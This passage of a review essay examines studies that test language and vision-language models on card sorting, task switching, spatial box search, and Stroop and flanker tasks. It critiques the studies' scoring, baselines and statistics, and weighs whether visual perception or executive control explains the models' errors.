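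No published study appears to have given a language model the full test, so it is unknown whether the models that got stuck in card sorting had formed an attentional set or had only learned particular answers.

### When a tool stops working

Agents built on language models face a similar problem when a tool they rely on fails without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, only one of which worked at any time. The first group worked for 15 turns and the second for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye continued each run in three ways: the second group kept working, the first group worked again, or the third group worked for the first time. The agents learned of a change only when their calls failed. Ye ran this 16 times with each of four models from 2026.

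| Share of turns completed after turn 40 | No change | Back to the first group | On to the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The no-change condition shows how often an agent fails when nothing changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite missed a fifth of its turns in this condition, so the hidden change explains only part of its low score with the third group.

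GPT-5.5 did best, but mainly by calling several groups at once. Even when nothing had changed, only about half of its calls went to the group that worked. A turn counted as complete if at least one call went to a working tool and the agent met the task's other requirements, so this hedging did not lower its score. In practice, it could be slow or expensive. Ye also used a stricter measure, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sent half its calls to the working group after each of two changes would score 0.25.

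Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. On the stricter measure, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The scores of MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely improved. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow this strategy but did not adopt it without being told to, perhaps because calling extra tools was a reasonable precaution.

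Ye argues that going back to the previous group is perseveration only if the agent had first settled on that group. In some DeepSeek runs, the agent chose one group early and kept choosing it whether or not it worked. An agent that does this has failed to learn from feedback, which is different from failing to let go of a rule that once worked.

### Two tasks and no cue

Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on card sorting and the Letter-Number Test. In the Letter-Number Test, the model is given a pair such as "m5" and reports either whether the letter is a vowel or consonant, or whether the number is odd or even. Psychologists normally use the test to study task switching. Kennedy and Nowak described both the letter task and the number task but gave no cue for which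 one applied, so the model had to work it out from feedback. Their version is therefore closer to set shifting with two possible rules.

Each run had 25 trials, and the rule changed after six successes in a row. Kennedy and Nowak also ran each task in its own context window for models that had done badly.

| Accuracy | Card sorting, rule changes | Card sorting, one rule | Letter-Number, task changes | Letter-Number, one task |
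|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.25 | 0.33–0.94 | 0.15 | 0.95–1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.23 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 70B | 0.32 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.77 | – |

They compared these scores with the lowest accuracy expected of a fully flexible player. With *t* possible rules and *n* successes before each rule change, such a player makes at most *t* − 1 errors for every *n* correct answers, so its accuracy should be at least *n*/(*n* + *t* − 1). This minimum is 6/8, or 0.75, for card sorting and 6/7, or about 0.86, for the Letter-Number Test. Only GPT-4 reached the minimum on both tests.

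Kennedy and Nowak conclude that Gemini could do the tasks but could not switch between them within one context window. They do not draw this conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo's card sorting, because the model failed to sort by shape or colour even when the rule never changed.

The comparison may not isolate switching even for Gemini. It scored a perfect 1.00 over eight runs of sorting by shape and eight of sorting by number. A model that had to guess the rule would have made some early mistakes, so the single-task instructions probably specified the rule. If so, the changing version required Gemini both to find the rule from feedback and to switch rules, and it may have failed because it could not do the first.

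The Letter-Number scores do offer some evidence of a failure to switch tasks. A model that started on the correct task and never switched would get the first six answers right and the next 19 wrong, for an accuracy of 0.24. A model that stayed on the wrong task throughout would score zero. Gemini's 0.23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.15 fit this pattern, but Kennedy and Nowak did not count perseverative errors, so this explanation remains a guess.

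### What a change of task costs

When people know which task to do, psychologists measure the switch cost, which is how much worse people do on trials where the task changes than on trials where it repeats. If someone's accuracy is 0.95 on repeat trials and 0.80 on switch trials, the switch cost in accuracy is 0.15. *Gearshift Fellowship* (2025), a study with a cued computer game, found that people's accuracy was 0.14 lower on switch trials and that they took 525 milliseconds longer.

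Most studies of language models use a cruder design, filling a conversation with examples of one task and then asking a single question from another. The question makes clear what to do, so the model doesn't have to discover the new task.

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy after such a conversation with accuracy when the question was asked alone. The researchers supplied correct answers for all the earlier exchanges, so the model could not be misled by earlier mistakes of its own. The changes in accuracy below are for multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra after six exchanges.

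| Earlier exchanges | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| Summarising articles | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |

Most switches lowered accuracy, but the percentages make the losses look larger than they were. The test had only 99 questions, and Mistral got 21% right with no conversation before them, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its relative loss of 22.6% was therefore about five questions. When the final question was about a film review, which all four models handled well, no switch changed accuracy by much more than 5%. Some of the lost marks also came from answers in the wrong format.

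Gupta and colleagues proposed a second measure, *τ*, that does not require knowing the correct answer. They take the answer *r*\* that the model gives to question *u* with no history, and calculate how much less probable it becomes after history *h*:

*τ* = average of log [*P*(*r*\* | *u*) / *P*(*r*\* | *u*, *h*)]

If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the term is log 2, or about 0.69. A value of zero means the history makes no difference on average. For algebra questions, Llama 2 had a *τ* of 9.91 after film reviews and 31.51 after other algebra questions, where there was no switch, so a large *τ* is not necessarily an effect of switching. The measure includes any influence of the conversation, even a harmless change in how the model words its answer.

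The choice of baseline affects the measured loss in accuracy too. Suppose the model in the first example, with 0.95 on repeats and 0.80 on switches, scores 0.90 with no history. Gupta and colleagues would report a loss of 11%, because they compare 0.80 with 0.90. Compared with the repeat trials, the loss is 16%. Examples of the same task often help a model, so accuracy can be lower on switches than on repeats partly because the model no longer has that help. In the algebra results, GPT-3.5 got about 36% right after other algebra questions, 31% with no history and 27% after questions about tweets. The benefit of the algebra examples accounts for about five of the nine points between repeating and switching.

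In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) used same-task examples as the baseline, which is closer to the human measure. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral on three text tasks and three image tasks. Scores on image tasks were 16% to 40% lower after three text examples than after three examples of the same image task. Switching from images to text lowered scores by at most 6%.

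Kawarada and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that switching from text to images interferes with the models. But image tasks may benefit more from examples. One of them scored captions by their similarity to captions written by people, and examples would show the model what style to use. The loss grew with the number of examples, which fits both explanations. A condition with no history would have helped distinguish them.

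Long conversations can lower accuracy even when the subject stays the same. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 16% after 64,000 tokens of questions from the same field and by 32% after questions from a different field. For Gemini Pro, the losses were 14% and 16%, so changing the field added little to the loss. Repeating the task description greatly reduced these losses, which suggests that the models gave too little weight to an instruction far back in the context.

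Real conversations also contain the model's own earlier answers. Li (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited these answers in completed conversations with five models. The earlier answers affected later performance on some tasks more than on others. The losses after a history of correct answers may therefore differ from those in ordinary use.

*AgentStream* (2026) compares how agents perform when tasks are done in sequence and when they are mixed together. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and a memory method called ACE averaged 68.2 in sequence and 60.1 when the tasks were mixed. Most of this difference came from one of the six sets of tasks, where the score fell from 96 to 62. With three other memory methods, mixing changed the average by no more than two points. The large loss therefore seems to depend on how ACE stores and reuses earlier experience rather than on a general difficulty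 with changing tasks.

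## Card sorting and box search in text and in images

When Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on card sorting, both did worse with pictures of the cards than with written descriptions. A gap like this may reflect poor vision rather than poor flexibility. NeuroCognition, a benchmark that Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh released in March 2026 and later revised, makes it easier to distinguish the two because it gives the same models the same tests in several formats. The researchers tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and eleven people. Two of the benchmark's three tests, card sorting and a box search that measures spatial working memory, concern executive functions. The third, Raven's matrices, tests abstract reasoning.

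### Searching boxes for tokens

The box search comes from CANTAB, a battery of computerised tests used in clinical research. According to the publisher's description, Cambridge Cognition's *Spatial Working Memory (SWM)*, the test requires "retention and manipulation" of what the person sees. The person opens boxes on a screen one at a time until a token turns up. The program then hides another token in a box that has not held one yet, and the search continues until every box has held a token.

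Suppose there are four boxes. A player opens box 1, which is empty, and then finds a token in box 3. Box 3 will not hold another token, but box 1 may hold the next one. If the player opens box 1 again and it is still empty, the token must be in box 2 or box 4.

Players can err by returning to a box that has already held a token, or by reopening a box they have already found empty in the current search. *Effects of dopamine D2/D3 receptor antagonism on human planning*, a drug study that used the test, treats the first error as forgetting. It also scores strategy by counting how often a person starts a search from a different box, because starting from the same box each time is efficient. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs this strategy, but damage to the temporal lobes does not. NeuroCognition does not score strategy, so it omits the part of the test with the most specific link to the frontal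 lobes.

The easy version has eight boxes and one type of token. The hard version has twelve boxes and two types of token. Each type has to turn up once in every box, so the player must find 24 tokens and keep track of each type separately. The text format numbers the boxes. The picture format scatters them over a grid, and the player answers with coordinates. A combined format shows the picture and reports the result of each move in writing.

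### What a visible history removes

People taking the clinical test have to remember what they found in each box. In NeuroCognition, the models' context window contained every earlier move and its result. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that this removes maintenance from the task and leaves only manipulation, which is updating the information and acting on it.

The researchers tested this in people by having the eleven participants play both with and without a written history. The average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981 with the history, and the gains were largest in the hard version. All the participants blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened. Practice may explain some of the improvement if they played with the history second, but the result supports the researchers' account of what makes the task hard for people.

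It is less clear that the history does the same for models. It includes outdated entries, such as "box 1 is empty" from an earlier search, and *Unable to Forget* showed that models often return an outdated value even when the current one is in view. In all 39 models tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier information disrupted the recall of later information more than the reverse, which is the opposite of the usual result when people learn pairs of items. If maintenance includes protecting current information from interference, a visible history does not remove the need for it. The box search then tests whether a model can work out the current state of the boxes from a growing and partly outdated history, which is a reasonable test of working memory but does not isolate manipulation.

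### How the two scores work

The box-search score multiplies the share of tokens found by the share of valid guesses that were not errors:

*S*(boxes) = (tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds 7 of 8 tokens and makes 3 errors in 40 valid guesses scores 0.875 × 0.925, or 0.81. An unlucky search can slightly raise the score, because making the same 3 errors over more guesses gives a lower error rate.

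The hard version of card sorting adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. The rule changes after five correct answers in a row instead of the usual ten, which leaves less time to get used to each rule. The instructions also give more help than usual. They name the possible features, warn that an error may mean the rule has changed, and tell the model to keep using the same feature after a correct answer.

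The score rewards speed in completing each rule:

*S*(cards) = (1/*R*) × Σ (5 / *g*ᵢ)

Here *R* is the number of rules in the test, six in the easy version and eight in the hard one, and *g*ᵢ is the number of guesses the player needed to complete rule *i*. An uncompleted rule adds nothing to the score. A player who completes four of six rules in 5, 8, 10 and 5 guesses scores (1 + 0.625 + 0.5 + 1)/6, or 0.52.

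Even an excellent player will rarely get close to 1, because a change of rule usually causes at least one error. A player who completes every rule in six guesses scores 0.83. The highest model score in any version, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.861 on the easy picture cards, corresponds to five errors in 35 guesses, in a test with five rule changes. Scores of around 0.8 therefore leave little room for improvement, and small differences between them may be due to lucky guesses about the next rule.

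### Strong on text, uneven on pictures

The table shows average scores on the hard versions of the tasks. The models could reason in writing before each answer. In card sorting, the feedback was written in both the text and image formats.

| Hard version | Boxes, text | Boxes, picture and text | Boxes, picture only | Cards, text | Cards, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.631 | 0.815 | 0.794 |
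| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.480 | 0.622 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.265 | 0.005 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.825 | 0.077 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.754 | 0.209 |
| o4-mini | 0.811 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.574 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.536 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.309 | 0.083 |
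| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.760 | 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| People, with history | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| People, without history | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.792 | 0.737 |

The models are more fairly compared with people who had a history, because the models always had one. On text, five models beat these people in box search, and seven scored no more than about 0.07 below them in card sorting. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made no errors in the hard text version of box search. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that people struggle to maintain information while language models struggle to manipulate it, though that may be true of the weaker models.

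People scored about the same with pictures as with text. In card sorting, so did GPT-5, the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, so not all models now show the large loss that Hao and colleagues found in older ones. The other models that sorted well from text did far worse with pictures. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.825 with text, level with people, but only 0.077 with pictures.

Box search from pictures was harder still. GPT-5 scored 0.989 with the picture and written reports, and 0.631 with the picture alone. But adding the reports lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average in the easy version from 0.630 to 0.256.

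That reversal may be chance, because results varied widely between runs with the same settings. Claude's score of 0.630 had a standard deviation of 0.41, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.793 in the hard version had a standard deviation of 0.24. In one of the conditions with automatic notes, Qwen3-VL's average of 0.318 came from one run in which it found every token and two in which it found none. The program generated new puzzles for each run, so some of the variation may come from the puzzles rather than the model.

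### Misreading the picture or losing track

Haznitrama and colleagues also counted errors by type. Choosing a coordinate where there is no box suggests the model has misread the picture. Returning to a box that has already held a token, or reopening one already shown to be empty, suggests the model has lost track of the search.

Many of the worst scores clearly come from the first problem. In the hard combined format, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a place with no box on about 121 of its 144 turns, so the task can hardly have tested its memory for the boxes. It scored 0.983 on the same task in text. Some of these misses may come from unclear cell numbering rather than failures of vision. The instructions for people explain that columns and rows are numbered from zero, but the prompt printed for the models does not. Unless the picture showed the numbering, a model could locate a box correctly and still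 name the wrong cell.

Some low scores reflect a failure to answer in the required form rather than a problem with vision or memory. GLM-4.6V scored zero on the easy picture version mostly because it gave an unusable answer on about 63 of its 64 turns.

The errors that look like losing track are harder to interpret. With only the picture, GPT-5 averaged 10.3 returns to boxes that had held a token and 14.7 reopenings of empty boxes per run in the hard version. With written reports, it averaged 0.7 and zero. It had the same number of boxes to track in both formats, so most of the extra errors probably began with a misread picture. A model that mistakes one token colour for another will record the wrong result and later open the wrong box, even if it tracks its record perfectly. The risk is greater in the hard version, where a token of mixed colours means the box holds both types.

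Card sorting has the same problem. In the easy version, Grok 4.1 Fast had a perseveration rate of zero with text and 0.324 with pictures. The model probably did not become less flexible when the cards became pictures. It needed about 38 guesses to complete its first picture rule, compared with 6 in text, so it was failing before there was an old rule to abandon. If a model cannot tell which cards share a feature, some of its wrong choices will match the previous rule by accident.

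GLM-4.5V is a better candidate for real perseveration. In the hard text version, it completed the first rule in about 7 guesses, as quickly as the leading models, and it never abandoned a rule that was working. Yet it completed only three of the eight rules on average, with a perseveration rate of 0.680. Poor vision cannot explain this result, because the text version had no images.

A more reliable way to separate the causes is to change the information a model receives and see which errors disappear. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example pictures. They had models describe each picture in words before trying to solve the puzzle, one picture at a time so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. Scores improved substantially on three sets of puzzles. The researchers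 also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception. That share may somewhat overstate what vision alone explains, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that misread a picture might have reasoned badly anyway.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested whether models' errors came from perception or reasoning. They first gave a weaker model a stronger model's description of the picture and counted how many of the weaker model's errors this corrected. Then they gave the weaker model's own description to the stronger model to see how many errors better reasoning would correct. The answer varied by model and by test. On one benchmark, better reasoning corrected more errors for two Qwen models, while better descriptions corrected more for Gemma-3-27B.

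NeuroCognition's formats allow a rougher version of the same comparison. GPT-5's drop in score with pictures nearly vanished when the results of its moves were written out, so its main difficulty was reading those results from the picture. Grok 4.1 Fast still failed with written results but succeeded when the boxes were numbered, so its difficulty was finding the boxes or giving their coordinates. Neither model's low score with pictures is good evidence of weak working memory.

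### What automatic notes change

In another experiment, Haznitrama and colleagues added notes to each turn. In box search, the notes listed which boxes had held each type of token and which ones the model had opened. These notes should have helped if the models were having trouble keeping track of the record. Across the eight models tested on the hard text version, the average gain was 0.07, which was not statistically significant (*p* = .161). The researchers take this as a sign that the models didn't need help with maintenance, or keeping information available, because they could already see the history.

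The individual scores suggest instead that notes may have helped models that were losing track. Notes slightly lowered the scores of the four models that were already above 0.85, which had little to gain. Among the other four, Qwen3-VL scored about the same with notes, while o4-mini rose from 0.811 to 0.935, GLM-4.6V from 0.574 to 0.803, and GLM-4.5V from 0.536 to 0.851. But the two GLM models also gave far fewer unusable answers with notes, so part of their improvement had nothing to do with memory.

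The notes could also confuse models. In one example, a model treated "Opened boxes: 12" as possibly meaning either twelve boxes or box number 12. In the easy combined format, notes made no consistent difference, possibly because most models could not locate the boxes.

In card sorting, the notes recorded which features the model's last six choices had matched and whether each choice was correct. Their benefit on the hard picture cards came close to significance (*p* = .052). The researchers attribute this to support for cognitive flexibility, because the notes keep track of the model's guesses about the rule. But a note such as "matching symbol color" also gives the model information it would otherwise have to read from the picture, so the benefit could come from better perception of earlier cards. Testing the same notes on text cards would help separate the two explanations.

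### Eleven people and ten models

The human participants were aged 18 to 29 and fairly familiar with cognitive tests. Their results show that healthy young adults find the tasks manageable and that pictures do not cause them serious trouble, but cannot establish a normal range for adults. The researchers call people's consistency across three runs of the box search good, but its reliability of 0.738 is just below the 0.75 threshold they cite.

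The two groups' scores are not fully comparable either. The human box-search scores exclude choices of a place with no box, which count as errors for the models. Based on GPT-5's average error counts, excluding those choices for it too would raise its hard picture score from 0.63 to about 0.70, still well below the human 0.957.

Some of the model averages also look irregular. The researchers describe three runs per condition, but Grok 4.1 Fast completed an average of 0.714 rules on the hard picture cards, which is five divided by seven and cannot be the average of three whole numbers. Gemini 3 Pro is listed as averaging seven completed rules in the easy text version, which has only six. All its figures for that version are consistent with averaging the three easy runs together with the three hard ones. If the hard runs were included by mistake, its real easy score was about 0.83 rather than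 0.804. These irregularities don't cast doubt on the large differences between text and pictures, but they are another reason not to rank the leading models by a few hundredths of a point.

Haznitrama and colleagues also tested whether the same versions are difficult for models and people. They ranked the ten versions of the two tasks by score and compared each model's order with the order for people. The correlation with the human order was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, similar to the typical agreement between two people. For the other eight models, it was near or below zero. They infer that the two leading models share some structure with human cognition.

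The scoring formulas offer a simpler explanation. People scored higher in every box-search version than in any card-sorting version, partly because the card-sorting score can't rise much above 0.85. A hypothetical model with a perfect score in all six box-search versions and the same lower score in all four card-sorting versions would have a correlation of 0.85 with people, higher than either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The other models correlate less with people mainly because they fail at box search with pictures. Comparing the order of difficulty within each task would be more informative, although there is little to compare with only six versions of box search and four of card sorting.

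The correlations with other benchmarks have a similar weakness. Across the ten models, the overall NeuroCognition score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. The usual 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 0.50 to 0.97. This is good evidence that generally stronger models tend to do better on NeuroCognition. The researchers also suggest that the tests measure something beyond general ability, but the correlation is not evidence for that.

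Scores on hard text card sorting had a correlation of 0.24 with scores on the task-switching test of Gupta and colleagues. A weak relationship would make sense, because that test does not require the model to discover a rule. But the interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, and the result depends heavily on two models, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL, which did badly at card sorting and well at task switching. Without them, the correlation is 0.88, but that figure depends on GLM-4.5V, which did badly at both. Ten models are too few to show whether set shifting and task switching are related abilities in language models.

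## Stroop and flanker tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models can detect ink colours, so researchers can give them the Stroop test in much the same form as people take it. Three research groups released results from such tests in 2025, and all found conditions in which a misleading word made models more likely to answer incorrectly. One group interprets this interference as a sign that human-like control has emerged in large models, while another interprets it as a sign that these models lack executive control.

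### What a congruency effect can show

Settling this dispute requires measuring more than the size of a congruency effect. Suppose four hypothetical models have to name the ink colour of a word, always choosing between two colours.

| Imaginary model | Congruent words | Incongruent words | Coloured rows of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the word and ignores the ink | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Sees the ink but cannot read | 100% | 100% | 100% |
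| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the word but usually overrides it | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The model that only reads has the largest possible congruency effect and no cognitive control. The model that cannot read has no congruency effect because it has no reading response to inhibit. Only the last model shows inhibition. It sometimes answers with the word, so the word does influence it, but it usually names the colour correctly. The rows of X are needed to check that a model can see colours, because a model can get every congruent word right by reading alone.

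Among models that can both read and see colours, a larger congruency effect normally means weaker control. Without reaction times, researchers have to look for the word's influence in a model's errors or in the probability it assigns to each answer.

### Forty-seven models on ten kinds of conflict

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the most optimistic conclusion in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, which they revised in February 2026. They tested 47 models, including open ones with 1 to 110 billion parameters. Besides Stroop and flanker tasks, they used more realistic images. In some, the model has to name a mislabelled object, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". In others, it judges a property, such as the mood of an elated person captioned "miserable". In a third set, the scene conflicts with general knowledge. For example, the model sees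 a giraffe standing in the ocean and has to say where giraffes naturally live.

An image generator made many of the labelled objects. For example, it made a picture of a car, added the words "This is a truck", and then changed only the label to "This is a car". This is a good control because the two conditions differ in little besides the label. Reviewers answered each question without seeing the intended answer, but the paper reports no human scores.

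Average accuracy fell from 0.852 on congruent trials to 0.567 on incongruent ones. The paper's breakdown by task looks very different.

| Standard tasks | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink colour | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.037 |
| Read the word | 0.953 | 0.938 | 0.015 |
| Flanker, letters | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.013 |
| Flanker, numbers | 0.859 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Name the object, label on its surface | 0.864 | 0.851 | 0.013 |
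| Name the object, word over the photo | 0.977 | 0.813 | 0.164 |
| Name the object, sentence over the photo | 0.977 | 0.825 | 0.152 |
| Name the object, sentence below the photo | 0.976 | 0.810 | 0.166 |
| Judge a property | 0.971 | 0.562 | 0.409 |
| Use general knowledge | 0.951 | 0.694 | 0.258 |

The headline average of 0.852 is lower than every congruent score in the table, so the two cannot describe the same data. The text also gives a flanker effect of 0.43 to 0.45, more than ten times the size in the table. The *t*-values and *p*-values beside the headline averages fit about 100 pairs of scores rather than 47.

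*Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the project, tested 108 models and found strong congruency effects on the Stroop task and both flanker tasks. The mismatch may arise because the headline averages come from this larger set, which may have included more weak models. This is a guess, but if it is right, the table is the better guide to the 47 models. The paper on the 47 models also gives a total task count of 4,410, which covers only the three realistic categories. With the Stroop and flanker tasks included, the printed counts add up to 7,142.

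According to the table, conflict had little effect on the classic tasks. Accuracy at naming the ink fell by less than four percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Accuracy fell significantly on only one of the two flanker tasks, the one with numbers. The flanker scores are far above the 40% to 60% that de Langis and colleagues found for incongruent strings in text-only models. This contrast fits the suspicion that the text models had trouble finding the middle letter, but the two studies used different models and answer rules.

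The simplest explanation of Stroop errors, that a model able to read the word answers with it, does not fit most of these models on the classic task, because it predicts an incongruent score near zero. It may fit a few of them. Wang and colleagues compared how well 43 models read the word and named the ink on the same images. The two scores were within five points of each other for 37 models, but the average gap across all 43 was 8.4 points in favour of reading, so the other six must have had an average gap of at least 29 points.

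When text and object competed in the photographs, 35 of the 47 models did clearly better when asked about the text. Average accuracy was 0.820 for the text and 0.721 for the object. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on data rich in text. Captions are also usually true, so a model that gives them some weight will often be right outside the laboratory. Relying on captions should reduce accuracy most when the picture is ambiguous, and the largest drop was indeed on questions about mood, style and other properties.

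The property scores are also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models do without a caption. A congruent caption gives the answer away, so the congruent score of 0.971 may reflect reading alone. If the models could recognise only 60% of these properties in uncaptioned pictures, the incongruent score of 0.562 would show poor perception and very little interference.

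### Model size in place of processing time

Their larger claim rests on an analogy with human timing. In the forced-response method, a person always answers on a fixed signal, and the experimenter controls processing time by varying how long before the signal the stimulus appears. With less than about 200 milliseconds, people guess. Between about 200 and 400 milliseconds, they show a strong congruency effect, and their accuracy on incongruent trials dips because the habitual response is ready before the correct one. With more time, they get most congruent and incongruent trials right.

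Wang and colleagues propose that parameter count affects models' performance much as processing time affects people's. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, small models showed a clear congruency effect and large ones showed little. The researchers also used harder "squared" tasks, which add a second conflict. On these, small models scored at chance on all trials, while larger models scored above chance on congruent trials and below chance on incongruent ones. People show a similar pattern at processing times of 200 to 400 milliseconds.

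They conclude from this that human-like control can emerge from ordinary training as models grow. They contrast this with earlier neural-network models of the Stroop task, beginning with one from 1990, in which the designers built special units to strengthen colour naming and weaken word reading. Most vision-language models name the ink colour correctly without such units.

That last observation does show that a network can follow the instruction to name the ink without a purpose-built control module. The analogy between model size and time is much weaker. The same person can be tested at 300 and 600 milliseconds, but a 2-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model usually also differ in their training data, image-processing component and release date. A larger model may see colours better or understand instructions better, and either would shrink the congruency effect. No single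 task shows the whole human curve in the models. The dip comes from the squared tasks and the recovery from the standard ones, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the largest models they tested do not recover on the squared tasks.

The length of a model's written reasoning is a more natural counterpart to human response time, because the same model can reason for longer on one trial than on another. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes research that used this measure with a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words faster when the categories are paired in line with common associations. Reasoning models took more steps with information that contradicted stereotypes than with information that matched them, much as people take more time. However, de Langis and colleagues found that reasoning about flanker strings was about the same length with and without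 conflict.

### A score below chance without any control

Wang and colleagues emphasize that accuracy dips below chance in the squared tasks. They argue that a shortcut would work better as models grew, so below-chance accuracy must come from real conflict processing. Each trial had two options, so chance was 0.5. Average accuracy across all the squared tasks was 0.634 on congruent trials and 0.297 on incongruent ones.

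But a model would also show this dip if it simply picked the option that looks the same as the original word. Luo and colleagues explain that in the squared Stroop task, the model sees a coloured word and two options, which are also coloured words, and has to choose the option whose meaning matches the ink of the original. If the original is RED in blue ink, the options are BLUE in red ink, which is correct, and RED in blue ink, which is identical to the original. The shortcut always fails on incongruent trials like this one. On a congruent trial, the original is RED in red ink and the options are RED in red ink and BLUE in blue ink. The identical option is now correct, so the shortcut always succeeds.

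The squared flanker task works the same way. The model has to choose the option whose middle letter matches the outer letters of the original. For AABAA, the right answer is BBABB and the wrong answer is AABAA.

A small model that cannot interpret the display will guess. A larger model that can identify the matching item but does not apply the unusual rule will score above 50% on congruent trials and below 50% on incongruent ones. If models only matched or guessed, their scores in the two conditions would average 50%.

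| Squared tasks | Congruent | Incongruent | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 0.591 | 0.366 | 0.48 |
| Flanker, numbers | 0.578 | 0.344 | 0.46 |
| Flanker, letters | 0.564 | 0.329 | 0.45 |

The averages are all slightly below 0.50, perhaps because some answers were unusable. They provide no evidence that the typical model could apply the rule, although a few models may have done so.

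Another result from Luo and colleagues is consistent with matching. In one condition, the outer and middle letters of the original agree, as in AAAAA, while the options are still BBABB and AABAA. Neither option is a copy of the original, but the wrong one, AABAA, shares four letters with it, and the right one, BBABB, shares only one. With letters, accuracy did not differ significantly between this condition and the fully incongruent one.

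Even if the comparison with human timing were right, the dip would be poor evidence of control. In people, it occurs after the habit has taken effect but before control has. The evidence for human control is the recovery that follows, which the models did not show on these tasks.

### One conflict before another

People usually show less interference from an incongruent word when they have just responded to another one. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and a common explanation is that the first conflict prompts the person to exert more control. Conflict adaptation would be better evidence of control than a congruency effect, which shows only that conflict impairs performance, not that the system adjusts to it.

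Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for this effect in 13 open models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families. Each image contained two coloured words, side by side or one above the other, and the model had to name both ink colours in order, using exactly two words. Hu compared images in which the first word was congruent, such as RED in red ink, with images in which it was incongruent, such as RED in blue ink. The second word was incongruent in both.

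Twelve of the 13 models gave a higher probability to the correct colour for the second word when the first word had also been incongruent. The effect could be large. InternVL 3.5 4B made errors on 17.5% of second words after a congruent first word and on only 2.5% after an incongruent one. The other model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, showed the opposite pattern. Hu suspects the task was too easy for it, since it never made a mistake. That may be right, but the 32-billion-parameter version never made a mistake either and still showed the usual effect.

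Researchers who study conflict adaptation in people have spent years ruling out other explanations for it, such as repetition. If two trials in a row share a colour or a word, a person may answer faster because part of the stimulus is familiar. Hu prevented this by never using the same colour in both words of an image, whether as ink or as text.

Another is contingency learning. If RED usually appears in blue ink, people learn to expect blue when they read it, and they get faster without exerting more control. *Robust evidence for proactive conflict adaptation in the proportion-congruent paradigm* (2022) separates this learning from adaptation in people and reports evidence of adaptation in every experiment. Learned pairings are unlikely to explain Hu's result, because each image was a separate test and the models' weights did not change between tests.

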